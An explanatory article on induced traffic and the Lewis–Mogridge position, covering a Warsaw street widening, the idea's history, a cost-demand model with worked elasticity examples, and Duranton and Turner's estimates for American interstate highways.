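# Induced demand and the Lewis–Mogridge position: why added capacity fills with more use

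## What is induced demand, and what did Lewis and Mogridge claim?

Induced demand is the extra use of a facility or resource that occurs when added capacity or efficiency makes it quicker or cheaper to use. Transport researchers developed the idea for roads, where it helps explain why streets widened to relieve congestion often fill up again. The Lewis–Mogridge position is a version of this idea which holds that traffic expands to meet the available road space. It is named after David Lewis, who published a paper on London traffic in 1977, and Martin Mogridge (1940–2000), a British transport researcher whose book *Travel in towns* (1990) is usually cited for the claim.

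### A widened street in Warsaw

Górczewska Street runs from the edge of Warsaw towards the centre. For years it had one lane each way. In 2006 the city opened a widened section, most of it with three lanes each way. A local campaign group later reported the traffic counts in an article, *Lewis-Mogridge position*, which put the street's capacity towards the centre at 1,500 vehicles an hour before the widening and 3,000 after it. Morning peak traffic at the counting point averaged about 1,400 vehicles an hour in the six years before 2006 and about 2,400 in the six years from 2006. Most of the rise came at once, from 1,400 in 2005 to 2,270 in 2006, with no upward trend afterwards.

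The group concludes that the Lewis–Mogridge position "works", and that the jams are now bigger. Its figures support a milder conclusion. Capacity doubled while peak traffic rose by about 70 per cent, so the street ran at roughly 94 per cent of its capacity before the widening and 81 per cent after. The group infers the bigger jams from these counts and the limits that traffic lights impose, not from measured journey times. The capacity figures are also rough, because the old street carried more than its supposed maximum in 2003 and 2004.

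The source of the extra thousand vehicles an hour is also unclear. The group rules out rerouting because traffic on two parallel roads hardly changed in 2006. By 2010, though, those two roads together carried about 725 fewer vehicles an hour than in 2005, while Górczewska carried about 1,300 more, so some of the later traffic may well have moved from them. Rising car ownership is another possible explanation, since Warsaw went from 411 vehicles per 1,000 inhabitants in 2002 to 580 in 2012. But ownership rises gradually and the traffic jumped within a year, which suggests that the widening caused the jump.

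### The terms

*Road capacity* is the traffic a road can carry. For a single street, engineers count vehicles per hour, as in Warsaw. For a whole city, researchers usually count lane-kilometres, which are road length multiplied by the number of lanes, so ten kilometres of four-lane road make 40 lane-kilometres. They measure road use in *vehicle-kilometres travelled* (VKT), the total distance driven by all vehicles. American sources use miles instead (VMT).

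Totals of this kind are necessary because a count on one street mixes new driving with driving that has only moved. *Induced traffic* is the net increase in vehicle travel across a network caused by added road capacity, excluding traffic that only changed route. Someone who switches from a parallel road to Górczewska raises the count there without adding to induced traffic, while someone who used to take the tram and now drives does add to it. Growth that would have happened anyway, because the population or its income rose, is not induced traffic. Some economists use "induced traffic" for the early response to a new road and "induced demand" for the later one.

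The usual explanation for why a wider road brings out new trips is that it lowers their *generalised cost*, which combines the money, time, unreliability and discomfort of a trip. Suppose a drive across town takes 30 minutes and £2 of fuel, and the driver values time at £12 an hour. Leaving comfort and reliability aside, the trip costs £8. If a wider road cuts the drive to 20 minutes, the cost falls to £6. Someone who values the visit at £7 would stay at home before the widening and drive after it.

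That person's trip was part of the *latent demand*, the trips people do not make now but would make at a lower generalised cost. Latent demand can be large in congested cities. According to *Lewis-Mogridge position*, the Polish engineer Wojciech Suchorzewski estimated in 1983 that by 1990 central Warsaw would have room for at most half of the cars whose owners wanted to drive there. The rest was latent demand. His estimate assumed no more than 240 cars per 1,000 inhabitants, well under half the number the city had by 2012.

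Some responses to a faster road take days and others take decades. The *short run* is the period before people and firms change their cars, homes, jobs and sites in response, and the *long run* is the period after. A commuter can change route or departure time the morning a road opens, but a family may take years to move further out because the drive is now bearable. A traffic count made soon after the opening will therefore miss some of the effect.

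Researchers put a number on the response with an *elasticity*, the percentage change in one quantity for a one per cent change in another. The one that matters most for roads is the elasticity of VKT with respect to lane-kilometres:

elasticity = percentage change in VKT ÷ percentage change in lane-kilometres

If a city adds 10 per cent to its lane-kilometres and VKT rises by 4 per cent as a result, the elasticity is 0.4. An elasticity is only meaningful if both quantities and the period are stated, since the long-run figure is usually larger.

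In health economics, the similar-sounding but unrelated term "supplier-induced demand" means care that patients accept because the doctor who provides it recommends it, but would not choose if they knew what the doctor knows.

### Where the idea came from

People noticed induced demand long before it had a name. In *The Paradox of Congestion*, Wood (2007) reports the transport researcher Phil Goodwin's remark that people first noted induced traffic in London in 1925, and that somebody has reached the same conclusion about every ten years since. In 1930 an executive of an electric railway company in St. Louis told a transport commission that wider streets produce more traffic and heavier congestion. The company competed with the car, so the executive was not a neutral witness, but people were clearly already discussing the idea.

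The American economist Anthony Downs stated the idea as a law in *The Law of Peak-Hour Expressway Congestion* (1962). He argued that on urban commuter expressways, peak-hour congestion "rises to meet maximum capacity". He based the argument on a model of how commuters decide to travel, which he applied to a city where everyone drives, one with cars and buses, and one where public transport runs on its own separate tracks. By the time of Reason's *Auto Mobility* (1993), a review of a later book by Downs, the law had been nicknamed the "iron law of freeway congestion". The nickname is broader than the law, which covers only urban commuter expressways at peak hours.

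Lewis's paper, *Estimating the influence of public policy on road traffic levels in greater London*, appeared in 1977 in the *Journal of Transport Economics and Policy*. Its title describes an attempt to measure how much policy changes the amount of traffic, an approach that departs from the habit of treating traffic as a given quantity that planners must make room for. The law about road space that now carries Lewis's name comes from Mogridge's 1990 book and goes well beyond the question in that title.

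In the same year J. M. Thomson, a British transport economist, proposed that the quality of peak-hour car travel in a city tends to equal that of its public transport. According to a principle of the traffic theorist John Wardrop, drivers spread themselves over the available routes until every route in use takes equally long. Thomson extended this principle to the choice between car and train. Clément (1995) points out in *La conjecture de M.J.H. Mogridge* that Thomson did not define "quality", and that Mogridge defined it as door-to-door travel time. Researchers at Britain's Transport and Road Research Laboratory criticised Mogridge heavily on this point.

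Mogridge's evidence came mostly from London. In *Jam Yesterday, Jam Today and Jam Tomorrow?*, a 1985 lunch-hour lecture at University College London, Mogridge said that traffic speeds in the centre had stayed at about 12 miles an hour for many decades. Traffic had doubled over the period of Mogridge's research, and Mogridge suggested that the door-to-door speed of public transport was keeping road speeds constant. Mogridge's 1990 book developed the argument at length and concluded that governments should shift their effort from building roads to improving public transport.

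London may not be typical. Clément did not find the same pattern in central Lyon between the mid-1970s and 1985. Car journeys took about as long as before, but public transport became about 15 per cent faster as the city opened three metro lines, and car trips fell by 6.5 per cent instead of growing. The comparison is loose because the Lyon surveys did not record distances, so Clément had to assume that trips had stayed the same length.

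It is unclear who first joined the names of Lewis and Mogridge, but it does not seem to have been Mogridge. In *The self-defeating nature of urban road capacity policy*, a review of three decades of dispute, Mogridge (1997) credits "notable contributions" to Downs, Thomson, Smeed, Zahavi, Bly and Webster, but not to Lewis. Clément wrote of "Mogridge's conjecture", and Wood discusses Mogridge's London results under the heading of the Downs–Thomson paradox. The combined name appears in encyclopaedias and in campaign material such as the Warsaw article. Researchers mostly write "induced demand" or "induced traffic", so searching only for "Lewis–Mogridge" will miss nearly all of the evidence.

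### Three claims under one name

People who cite the Lewis–Mogridge position can mean at least three different things, and evidence for one is often presented as evidence for another. A hypothetical city has 1,000 lane-kilometres of main road and 10 million vehicle-kilometres travelled (VKT) a day, so an average lane carries 10,000 vehicles a day. The city then adds 100 lane-kilometres, or 10 per cent.

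- The partial claim is that some of the new capacity fills. With an elasticity of 0.4, VKT rises to 10.4 million and the average lane carries about 9,450 vehicles. The roads are busier in total and a little less crowded lane by lane.
- The proportional claim is that traffic grows in step with capacity, an elasticity of about one. VKT rises to 11 million, the average lane carries 10,000 vehicles again, and congestion is back where it started.
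- The worsening claim is that journeys become slower than they were before the city built anything. This is a claim about time, so no figure for VKT can establish it alone. It could come true if VKT rose by more than 10 per cent, or if buses and trains lost passengers to the new road and ran less often.

When the capacity of Górczewska Street doubled, its peak traffic rose by 70 per cent. This fits the partial claim, that traffic grows to fill some of the added capacity but not all of it. The 70 per cent also includes drivers who moved from parallel roads, so the increase in new traffic was smaller.

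Downs's law of 1962 is closest to the proportional claim. If peak traffic always rises to the maximum a road can carry, doubling that maximum doubles the peak traffic. But the law covers only peak-hour traffic on commuter expressways. Later economists restated it for total VKT, under the name "fundamental law of road congestion", and tested it in that form.

Mogridge made both of the stronger claims. He put the proportional claim as "Traffic expands to meet the available road space", and the steady 12 miles an hour in central London is the kind of evidence that would support it. A constant speed does not support the worsening claim, which requires the speed to which traffic returns to drop. Mogridge defended that claim on the ground that new roads draw passengers away from public transport, but he worded it carefully, saying that more capacity in congested conditions "can make congestion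 worse". Clément quotes a version without the "can", in which every new road investment in a congested urban area lowers the average speed of roads and public transport together. A single well-documented city would be enough to prove Mogridge's careful version, while the version Clément quotes fails if any congested city builds a road and gets lasting relief.

There is no good reason to attribute either of the stronger claims to Lewis's 1977 paper, because an estimate of how policy influences traffic is compatible with all three claims.

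None of the three implies that new roads are never justified, and neither does the Lewis–Mogridge position. Under that position, planners should judge a road as part of the whole transport system, including people's reasons for travelling. Even a road that fills completely carries more people than it did before. An Access Magazine article on why widened roads clog again adds that the worst of the peak may get shorter and other routes may become less crowded. The position also has little bearing on places without congestion. *Lewis-Mogridge position*, though strongly supportive of the idea, exempts roads outside the city, where there is no latent demand and a new road can attract development as planners hope. British officials had to consider what a filled road is worth after 1994, when a government advisory committee accepted that new roads induce traffic. Economists had been arguing since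 the nineteenth century about a closely related question, the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient use of a fuel raises the total amount burned.

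## Why does traffic grow when a road is widened?

The partial, proportional and worsening claims differ on how much traffic grows after a city adds road space. Two curves, one for the time and money a trip takes and one for what trips are worth to people, explain why it grows at all. They also show which facts about a city determine whether the partial or the proportional claim holds there. The worsening claim requires further assumptions, mostly about public transport.

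### Where cost meets demand

*The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion* (Duranton and Turner, 2011) gives a compact version of the model with two curves. The first shows the average cost of driving, which rises with traffic because every car on a busy road slows the others. The second shows willingness to pay, which falls with each additional trip because people would make some trips at almost any cost and others only if they are quick and cheap.

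Traffic settles where the curves cross. With less traffic than that, a trip would cost less than it was worth to some people still at home, and they would set out. With more, some drivers would be paying more than their trips were worth, and they would stop. In symbols:

P(Q) = AC(Q, R)

Here Q is traffic, R is road capacity, P(Q) is the value of the least valuable trip anyone makes, and AC(Q, R) is the average generalised cost of a trip.

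Widening the road shifts the cost curve to the right, because the same traffic now moves faster, but doesn't move the demand curve. The two curves now cross further down the demand curve, where there is more traffic and a lower cost per trip. NCST's *Background on Induced Travel*, a guide that accompanies an American calculator of induced travel, explains the effect the same way, treating travel time as the "price" of driving.

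The demand curve can also shift for reasons unrelated to roads. Downs (2004), in *Why Traffic Congestion Is Here to Stay. . . and Will Get Worse*, mentions the San Francisco Bay Area, where congestion grew much worse during the internet boom of the late 1990s and fell markedly after 2000, with no major change in population. Downs also reports that American urban lane-miles rose by 37 per cent while vehicle miles rose by 80 per cent. Even if traffic grew in proportion to road space, new roads would account for less than half of that increase, and other causes for the rest.

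### How large is the response?

Two numbers determine the size of the response. Let *b* be the percentage rise in the cost of a trip when traffic grows by one per cent on the same road, and let *e* be the percentage fall in traffic when the cost of a trip rises by one per cent. If both stay constant, then:

cost varies as (Q/R)^b

traffic varies as cost^(−e)

Putting the first line into the second gives Q proportional to (Q/R)^(−be). Collecting the Qs on one side gives Q^(1+be) proportional to R^(be), and therefore:

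elasticity of traffic with respect to capacity = be / (1 + be)

Suppose a road carries 10,000 trips a day at a cost of £8 each, and b and e both equal 2, so the elasticity is 0.8. The city then adds 10 per cent to the road's capacity. If the number of trips stayed the same, the cost of each would fall by 17.4 per cent, to £6.61. But at £6.61 people would want to make about 14,600 trips, and that many trips would raise the cost to about £14. The two curves cross at about 10,790 trips and £7.70, so traffic grows by 7.9 per cent and the cost of a trip falls by 3.7 per cent.

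The driver who values a visit across town at £7 therefore makes the trip only at first. On the first mornings, the drive costs £6.61, so the visit is worth it. Once other people notice the faster road, the cost climbs back above £7 and the visit is no longer worth the drive. The drivers who stay are those whose trips are worth between £7.70 and £8.

An engineer who assumes fixed traffic will expect the 17.4 per cent. That is an ordinary starting point, and *Transportation Network Analysis* (Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan, 2025), a graduate textbook, introduces demand that responds to cost as an extension of the basic model. The table shows how much the result depends on this assumption. In every row, capacity rises by 10 per cent and b stays at 2.

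| Response of demand to cost (e) | Elasticity of traffic to capacity | Change in traffic | Change in cost of a trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed traffic) | 0 | 0% | −17.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | +4.9% | −9.1% |
| 1 | 0.67 | +6.6% | −6.2% |
| 2 | 0.80 | +7.9% | −3.7% |
| 5 | 0.91 | +9.1% | −1.7% |
| No limit | 1 | +10% | 0% |

For small additions to capacity, the elasticity is also the share of the expected saving that new traffic uses up. If the elasticity is 0.8, drivers keep about a fifth of the saving predicted by a forecast that assumes traffic won't grow.

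The value of b depends on how crowded the road is. Much of a trip's cost, such as fuel and the time the drive would take on an empty road, depends little on other cars. Suppose delay rises with the fourth power of the ratio of traffic to capacity. If delay makes up half the cost of a trip, b is 2. If it makes up a twentieth, b is 0.2, and with e still at 2 the elasticity drops from 0.8 to about 0.29. Widening a quiet road therefore attracts little new traffic, because it saves drivers little time.

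### Growth in exact proportion, and beyond

The elasticity in the table approaches one as e rises, but reaches it only if e is infinite. An elasticity of one means that traffic grows in proportion to capacity, so a trip takes as much time and money as it did before the widening. The new drivers could have made the same trips for the same time and money before, but did not. With an unchanged demand curve, this can happen only if demand is perfectly elastic, meaning that there is an unlimited number of further trips worth exactly the time and money a trip takes now.

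Duranton and Turner, whose estimate for American interstate highways is close to one, accept this implication and say the working-paper version of their article contains evidence that demand is nearly flat. Nearly flat demand is hard to believe for one city's residents in one year, but it is easier to believe over twenty years, because people and firms can arrive from elsewhere and whole suburbs can grow up around a road.

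Some roads are an exception that matters for Downs's law of peak-hour congestion, because they have a hard ceiling on how many vehicles can get through per hour, however long the queue gets. In the formula, b is then very large, and the elasticity is close to one even if demand responds only moderately. Raising the ceiling by 10 per cent lets about 10 per cent more vehicles through. The road can be as full as before, but the cost of a trip still falls, by 4.7 per cent if e is 2, because extra people will use the road only if the queue is shorter.

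Anas (2024), in *“Downs's Law” under the lens of theory*, reads Downs as saying that expressways lower congestion even though they reach their maximum flow. Anas objects that Duranton and Turner measure congestion by VKT relative to the length of roads, whereas most urban economists use the word to mean delay. In the simple model the two measures agree, since delay depends only on traffic per unit of capacity. They can differ at a bottleneck, where the queue can shrink while the flow stays at its maximum. Manville (2024), in *Induced Travel Estimation Revisited*, a review of the dispute over Californian traffic forecasts, defends VKT as a reasonable but imperfect stand-in for congestion, because speed data for whole networks have long been hard to assemble.

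For the elasticity to pass one, the road has to do something besides relieve crowding. Suppose that each one per cent of new capacity also raises the number of trips people want to make at any given cost by *s* per cent. The elasticity becomes:

(be + s) / (1 + be)

This is greater than one only if s is greater than one. Migration alone seems too weak to raise s that far. Duranton and Turner cite their earlier finding that 10 per cent more road raises a metropolitan area's population by about 2 per cent over twenty years. If the newcomers drive as much as everyone else, s is 0.2, and the elasticity in the worked example rises from 0.80 to 0.84.

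A better candidate is the coverage effect, described by Hsu and Zhang (2014) in *The fundamental law of highway congestion revisited*, in which a longer network attracts more traffic than a shorter one of the same capacity. Hsu and Zhang find that this effect plays a critical role in Japan, where they estimate an elasticity of 1.24 to 1.34 for national expressways. Extra lanes on an existing urban motorway do not open up new places, and Manville points out that they can remove some when the state demolishes buildings to make room. But Manville makes an exception for the second lane on a one-lane road, which can more than double how well the road works because one slow or broken-down vehicle can hold up everybody on a single lane.

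### Triple convergence

The model gives a total and leaves open who the extra drivers are. Downs's answer for the rush hour is the principle of triple convergence. He imagines a commuter freeway on which traffic crawls for at least half an hour every morning, and which doubles in capacity overnight. The next day everyone drives fast. Then word gets around, and drivers converge on the freeway from three directions:

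- from other times, because people who had been leaving early or late to avoid the jam go back to the hour they prefer;
- from other routes, because the freeway is now quicker than the back roads;
- from other modes, because some people who had been taking the bus or train now drive.

Within a short time, Downs writes, the freeway is as congested at the peak as it was before.

Very little of this additional peak traffic needs to be induced traffic. Drivers who change only their route or departure time add little or nothing to total vehicle-kilometres travelled (VKT), and few drivers will have switched from buses or trains in most American cities, where nearly 88 per cent of commuters already use private vehicles by Downs's figures. Manville notes that Downs's argument would hold even if a wider road induced no new travel. VTPI, a transport research institute in Victoria, Canada, uses a separate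 term, "generated traffic", for all the additional peak traffic on a road, whether or not the driving is new.

The convergence leads to new driving indirectly. Drivers who leave a busy main road for the widened freeway free up space on the main road, and the faster traffic there encourages other people to drive. Manville thinks that some, perhaps most, of the travel a widening induces takes place away from the widened road. A traffic count on the widened road misses that travel. The refilling stops when the freed space is on roads that few other people want to use, such as quiet residential streets.

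How fast this happens depends on how many drivers look for a better route. In his 1962 article, Downs divided drivers into a minority of "explorers", who keep testing alternatives, and a majority of "sheep", who stick to what they know. Manville reports a suggestion by David Metz, who studied a widened English motorway, that satellite navigation has made drivers converge faster, in effect turning sheep into explorers.

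Downs applies the principle to other remedies too. If some commuters work from home, or switch to a new railway beside the freeway, other drivers take the room they leave. In the model, with b and e at 2, other drivers take most of that room but not all of it. If 10 per cent fewer people want to drive at any given cost, traffic falls by only 2.1 per cent. Downs cites Portland, Oregon, which doubled its light rail system in the 1990s without lasting relief on its roads. He exempts only road pricing and higher petrol taxes from the principle, since both keep driving expensive after the queue has gone.

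### The slower responses

Triple convergence covers only the quick responses. Over the following months and years, people start driving to the supermarket they like instead of the acceptable one nearby, in one of Manville's examples. They also make some trips they would otherwise have skipped, and some households buy a first or second car. Downs thinks cheaper driving helped raise the share of American households with a car from 86 per cent in 1983 to 92 per cent in 1995. Those savings came from cheap petrol and more efficient engines, but saving time should also encourage people to own cars.

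The slowest responses involve buildings. A faster road to the edge of a city makes distant homes more attractive, so developers build there, and the people who move in drive back to their jobs. Manville warns against counting all their driving as induced. They would have driven wherever they lived, so only the extra driving counts. That amount is large if they would otherwise have rented flats near their work and small if they would have picked another distant suburb, and nobody can observe which they would have chosen. New links can reduce driving. A bridge between two towns whose nearest crossing was ten miles away shortens every existing trip between them, though it will also encourage more trips.

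Each of these responses makes demand more sensitive to cost, which raises e. If e were 0.5 in the first months and 2 after twenty years, the elasticity would rise from 0.5 to 0.8, and drivers' saving would shrink from 9.1 to 3.7 per cent. These figures are illustrative, but they show why early results overstate a new road's lasting benefit. Robert Cervero, an American planning scholar, complained in ACCESS Magazine that past studies had concentrated on travel soon after a road opened and had failed to show the effects on land development.

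When an American metropolitan area gets 10 per cent more interstate highway, Duranton and Turner estimate that 19 to 29 per cent of the additional interstate traffic comes from trucks, 9 to 39 per cent from residents driving more, 5 to 21 per cent from people moving in, and at most 10 per cent from drivers who left other roads in the same area. Together, these four sources account for between a third and 99 per cent of the increase. Some of the truck traffic may have come from highways in other regions, in which case it is new to the city but not to the country. The small share from local rerouting is consistent with triple convergence only because Downs was describing one freeway in the rush hour, while Duranton and Turner were counting all the traffic on a whole class of roads, at all hours.

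### Why the peak can shorten and stay congested

Widening a road may make the jam start later, even if drivers still sit in it at half past eight. Suppose 6,000 drivers all want to reach the centre by nine o'clock, and the only road has a bottleneck that lets through 3,000 cars an hour. The rush lasts two hours, and the first drivers arrive at seven. The city widens the bottleneck to 4,000 cars an hour, and the number of drivers grows by 10 per cent, to 6,600. The rush now lasts 99 minutes and starts at about 7.21. The road is still full throughout the rush, so a driver who travels at half past eight may well conclude that the widening achieved nothing.

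The benefit goes partly to people who had been getting up early to avoid the queue. The wait should also shrink. The first driver to arrive meets no queue but has a long time to fill before work, while one who arrives just before nine has waited longest. If everyone can choose when to travel, the longest wait must be about as unpleasant as arriving first, or people would keep switching. So when the first drivers arrive later, the longest wait gets shorter. It would return to its old length only if the number of drivers grew to 8,000, in step with capacity. This is more hopeful than Downs's statement that the road ends up as congested as before, although he too allows for a shorter peak.

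The example also shows why rush-hour counts are a poor guide to induced traffic. Between eight and nine, the flow rises by a third, from 3,000 cars to 4,000, although only 10 per cent more people are driving. Some of the sudden jump on Górczewska Street in Warsaw in 2006 could have come from commuters who already used the street and began travelling closer to their preferred time.

### What the result depends on

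Four conditions lie behind all of this, and none of them is peculiar to roads.

- **Added capacity makes use cheaper.** Cervero's contrast is between a twelve-foot lane along a congested urban corridor, which brings out traffic, and the same lane on a quiet stretch beyond the suburbs, which does not. VTPI compares urban traffic to a gas that expands to fill the available space. The comparison suits a crowded city, but a gas fills any container, and traffic leaves plenty of country roads empty.
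- **Demand responds to the lower cost.** There has to be latent demand. Manville compares new roads with new housing, which cannot attract residents by itself. Where everyone who might want to drive somewhere already does, e is close to zero and the drivers keep nearly all the time they save.
- **Users slow one another.** This condition uses up the saving, and it also limits the growth. Suppose that the cost of a trip fell by the same 17.4 per cent on roads that never got crowded, because fuel became cheaper. With e at 2, traffic would grow by 46 per cent instead of 7.9 per cent, and each driver would keep the full saving.
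- **Delay rations access instead of price.** Downs defines congestion as waiting in line for limited road space, and people join the line without regard to those behind them. In *Still Stuck in Traffic*, Downs (2004) points out that commuters who drive onto a crowded expressway do not pay for the delay they impose on others. In the worked example, before the widening, one more driver bears a cost of £8 and adds £16 to the costs of everyone else combined. If a toll that rose with demand covered the difference, people with less valuable trips would stay away because of the price, and the new lane could remain fast.

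## How much traffic does added road capacity create?

Studies of whole cities and regions measure induced traffic by relating total vehicle-kilometres travelled (VKT) to lane-kilometres. The best-known result, for American metropolitan areas, is that 10 per cent more interstate highway leads to about 10 per cent more interstate traffic, an elasticity of one. Other estimates range from about 0.1 to more than 1.8, largely because researchers counted different roads and used different methods to separate cause from effect.

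### Why a correlation can mislead

Governments don't build roads at random, so dividing traffic growth by road growth can give a misleading elasticity. Suppose that 10 per cent more road causes 7 per cent more traffic, an elasticity of 0.7, and that two cities each add 10 per cent. One is booming, and its traffic would have grown by 8 per cent anyway. With the new roads it grows by 15 per cent, which gives an elasticity of 1.5. The other city is losing jobs, and its government builds roads to try to revive it. Traffic there would have fallen by 5 per cent, so it rises by only 2 per cent, which gives 0.2.

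In ACCESS Magazine, Robert Cervero criticized earlier researchers for confusing the two directions of causation. Fast roads encourage travel, but governments also build roads in response to heavy traffic, and very few studies had accounted for both.

The earliest area-wide studies compared places with more and less road. In the 1990s researchers began to follow the same places over time. Hansen and Huang (1997) did this for urban counties and metropolitan areas in California, and Noland (2001) for American states. Comparing a place with its own past removes the influence of anything permanent about it, such as its hills or street plan, but not the influence of a temporary boom that brings both traffic and roads. Duranton and Turner report that studies of this kind generally put the elasticity between 0.3 and 0.7. They also consider a state too large a unit, since new lanes in Buffalo are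 unlikely to change how people drive in New York City.

Cervero and Hansen (2002) tried to deal with the boom with instrumental variables. An instrumental variable here is something that affects traffic only by affecting how many roads a place has. If places that have more road for that reason also have more traffic, the roads are the likely cause. Cervero and Hansen used about twenty instruments describing politics and physical geography. Duranton and Turner object that geography, and climate in particular, also affects how much people want to drive, which disqualifies it as an instrument. Using so many instruments at once also tends to pull the result back towards the ordinary correlation.

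Other attempts had similar faults. Noland and Cowart (2000) used population density, which directly affects driving. Fulton and colleagues (2000) used road growth in the preceding years, but a city in a long boom builds roads year after year, so its earlier road growth reflects the same boom.

### American interstates, 1983 to 2003

Duranton and Turner studied the 228 metropolitan areas that had interstate highways in 1983, 1993 and 2003. Over those twenty years, the average area's interstate lane-kilometres grew by 12 per cent and its interstate VKT by 105 per cent. Even if traffic grows in exact proportion to road space, the new lanes account for only about 12 of those 105 percentage points. The rest had other causes, and the average lane carried nearly twice as many vehicles a day in 2003 as in 1983.

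To isolate the part due to roads, they estimated versions of this equation:

ln(VKT) = constant + ρ × ln(lane-kilometres) + other characteristics of the city + error

Because the equation uses logarithms, ρ is the elasticity. The error term contains every influence on traffic that the researchers did not measure, and the estimate of ρ is biased if those influences are related to the amount of road. Duranton and Turner therefore estimated ρ in three ways. The last column of the table gives the 95 per cent confidence interval, about two standard errors either side of the estimate.

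| Method | Comparison | Elasticity | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple regression | Cities with more and less interstate | 0.86 | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| Changes over time | Cities whose interstates grew faster and slower over a decade | 1.00 | 0.92 to 1.08 |
| Instrumental variables | Cities with more and less interstate for historical reasons | 1.03 | 0.81 to 1.25 |

The simple regression controls for population, geography and region. Without those controls the elasticity is 1.24, because large cities have more of both roads and traffic. Traffic and population growth may also influence each other, so when Duranton and Turner analyzed changes over time, they replaced each city's actual population growth with the growth expected from its mix of industries.

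They prefer the figure of 1.03, which rests on three historical instruments. One is a count of the routes taken by exploring expeditions between 1835 and 1850, such as an 1849 search for a commercial route from San Antonio to El Paso. Explorers and the engineers who later laid out highways were both looking for an easy way across country. Another is a measure of the railways of 1898. Private companies had built them to make money fairly soon, and many abandoned lines later became roads.

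The remaining instrument is a 1947 federal highway plan, which was meant to connect the main cities by direct routes and to serve national defence. The plan gave more kilometres of highway to cities with larger populations in 1950, so the instrument is valid only if the equation also controls for population. Planned kilometres were unrelated to a city's population growth around 1947, which suggests that the planners were serving existing cities rather than anticipating growth.

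These instruments are far more convincing than climate or density because none of the explorers, railway companies or planners could have known how much people in a given city would want to drive in 1993.

The instrumented estimates are 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the simple ones, though some of the differences are small enough to be chance. Duranton and Turner infer that lanes went disproportionately to cities with less demand for travel. In earlier work they had found more road building in cities that were losing jobs. A sceptic might expect governments to build where traffic is growing, but then the simple estimates would exaggerate the effect of roads and be higher than the instrumented ones.

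### How firm is the estimate?

The confidence interval around the elasticity estimate of 1.03 is wide enough that traffic per lane could either fall or rise after an expansion. If capacity grew by 10 per cent, an elasticity of 0.81 would leave the average lane with 1.8 per cent less traffic than before, and one of 1.25 with 2.4 per cent more. Of the three claims made under the Lewis–Mogridge name, the data fit the proportional claim best but do not rule out the partial one.

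The answer also depends somewhat on the choice of instrument. The 1947 plan alone gives 1.10, the railways alone 1.03, and the expeditions alone 0.75, with an interval from 0.40 to 1.10. A standard test finds no significant conflict among the three, but the estimates are so imprecise that it could easily miss one. Together, the instruments are also close to the usual threshold for being too weak, which is the point where they predict the amount of road too loosely to give a stable result. Duranton and Turner repeated the estimate with a method that is more reliable when instruments are weak and got 1.05, which is reassuring.

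Cities at crossroads raise a further doubt. A place where several long-distance routes meet would have attracted explorers, railway companies and highway planners, but it would also attract trucks passing through, regardless of its number of lanes. The instruments would then be related to traffic for reasons other than road capacity, and the estimated elasticity would be too high. The truck figures give this suspicion some support. The elasticity of truck traffic with respect to interstate lane-kilometres is about 1.2 in the simple regressions and more than 2 with the instruments.

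Comparing changes over time largely avoids this problem, since a city's location stays the same, but it is vulnerable to errors in the data. Duranton and Turner calculated both VKT and lane-kilometres from the same official reports of road length. If a state leaves out a stretch of interstate one year, both totals fall together and the estimated elasticity moves towards one. Such errors may be common. In 115 of the 456 decade-long changes they studied, a city's recorded interstate shrank by more than 5 per cent, although governments rarely remove interstates. Duranton and Turner attribute the shrinkage to temporary closures and measurement error.

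They argue that methods relying on such different comparisons would be unlikely to agree unless they were all right. This is a good argument, because a reporting error in 1993 is unrelated to the railways of 1898. It would be stronger if the likely errors pushed the estimates in opposite directions. But the crossroads problem raises the instrumented estimate and the data problem pushes the other towards one, so both could hide a true value somewhat below one. The evidence for American interstates seems to support a range of about 0.8 to 1.1.

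If roads cause traffic, traffic should have grown more between 1993 and 2003 in cities that built more lanes in that decade. It did, and the elasticity is the same whether or not the equation includes lanes from the decade before. But traffic growth between 1983 and 1993 also has a small positive relation to lanes that cities built afterwards, perhaps because governments respond to traffic after a delay or because the same cities keep building.

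The fundamental law of road congestion implies that if each city has a natural level of traffic per lane, cities above their level should fall back towards it. Duranton and Turner also tested this, and found that traffic per lane grew by 1 to 2 per cent less over a decade in cities that started with 10 per cent more of it. This fits the law, but at that rate half of any gap between otherwise similar cities would take about three to six decades to close. When they compared each city with its own average instead, almost the whole gap closed within a decade, though they suspect that measurement error inflates that result.

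### Adding up the new interstate traffic

Duranton and Turner derive their wide ranges for the sources of new interstate traffic from four separate calculations. Each starts with an average metropolitan area that gets 10 per cent more interstate, which they estimate raises its interstate vehicle-kilometres travelled (VKT) by 10.3 per cent.

| Source | Calculation | Added interstate VKT | Share of the increase |
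|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks | Trucks drive 13% of interstate VKT, and their driving rises by 15 to 23% | 2.0 to 3.0% | 19 to 29% |
| Residents | Household driving on all roads rises by 1.1%, either spread over all roads or entirely on interstates | 0.9 to 4.1% | 9 to 39% |
| Newcomers | Population rises by 2.1%, and each 1% adds 0.3 to 1.0% to traffic | 0.6 to 2.1% | 5 to 21% |
| Other roads | Major urban roads, which carry twice as much traffic as interstates, lose up to 0.5% of it | 0 to 1.0% | 0 to 10% |

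The midpoints of the ranges for the four sources add up to only about two thirds of the increase. The table omits some traffic, notably cars passing through from elsewhere and cars driven for business, because the household survey does not cover them. The total may also be too high. If the true elasticity were 0.81, the midpoints would account for about 85 per cent of the new traffic.

The truck figure deserves particular caution because it rests on the instrumented estimate that the crossroads problem would inflate most. Duranton and Turner also suggest that long-haul drivers choose routes with better highways, so some of the added truck traffic may have moved from other regions.

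### What happens on the other roads?

Duranton and Turner tested the fundamental law on interstate traffic, but most driving takes place on other roads. In American urbanised areas, interstates make up about 1.5 per cent of road length and carry 24 per cent of VKT. If interstate traffic rises by 10.3 per cent and traffic on other major roads falls by half a per cent, total driving in the city rises by only about 2 per cent.

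The household survey shows a response of similar size. Residents of areas with 10 per cent more interstate drive about 1.1 per cent more on a typical day, and commuters travel about 1 per cent further to work. Over a whole year, households in these areas drive closer to half a per cent more. These figures allow for population, so they exclude driving added by newcomers. They are imprecise, and the daily figure could be anything from almost zero to about 2 per cent.

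Ten per cent more interstate raises a city's driving by 2 per cent, so people who say it means 10 per cent more driving are overstating the finding several times over. But the extra interstate adds only 0.15 per cent to the length of the city's road network, and a 2 per cent rise in driving is large for so little road.

Duranton and Turner found surprisingly little diversion of traffic between types of road. In their preferred comparison, a 10 per cent increase in urban interstate capacity goes with a fall of about 0.5 per cent in traffic on other major urban roads, and a 10 per cent increase in the capacity of those roads goes with a fall of about 1 per cent in urban interstate traffic.

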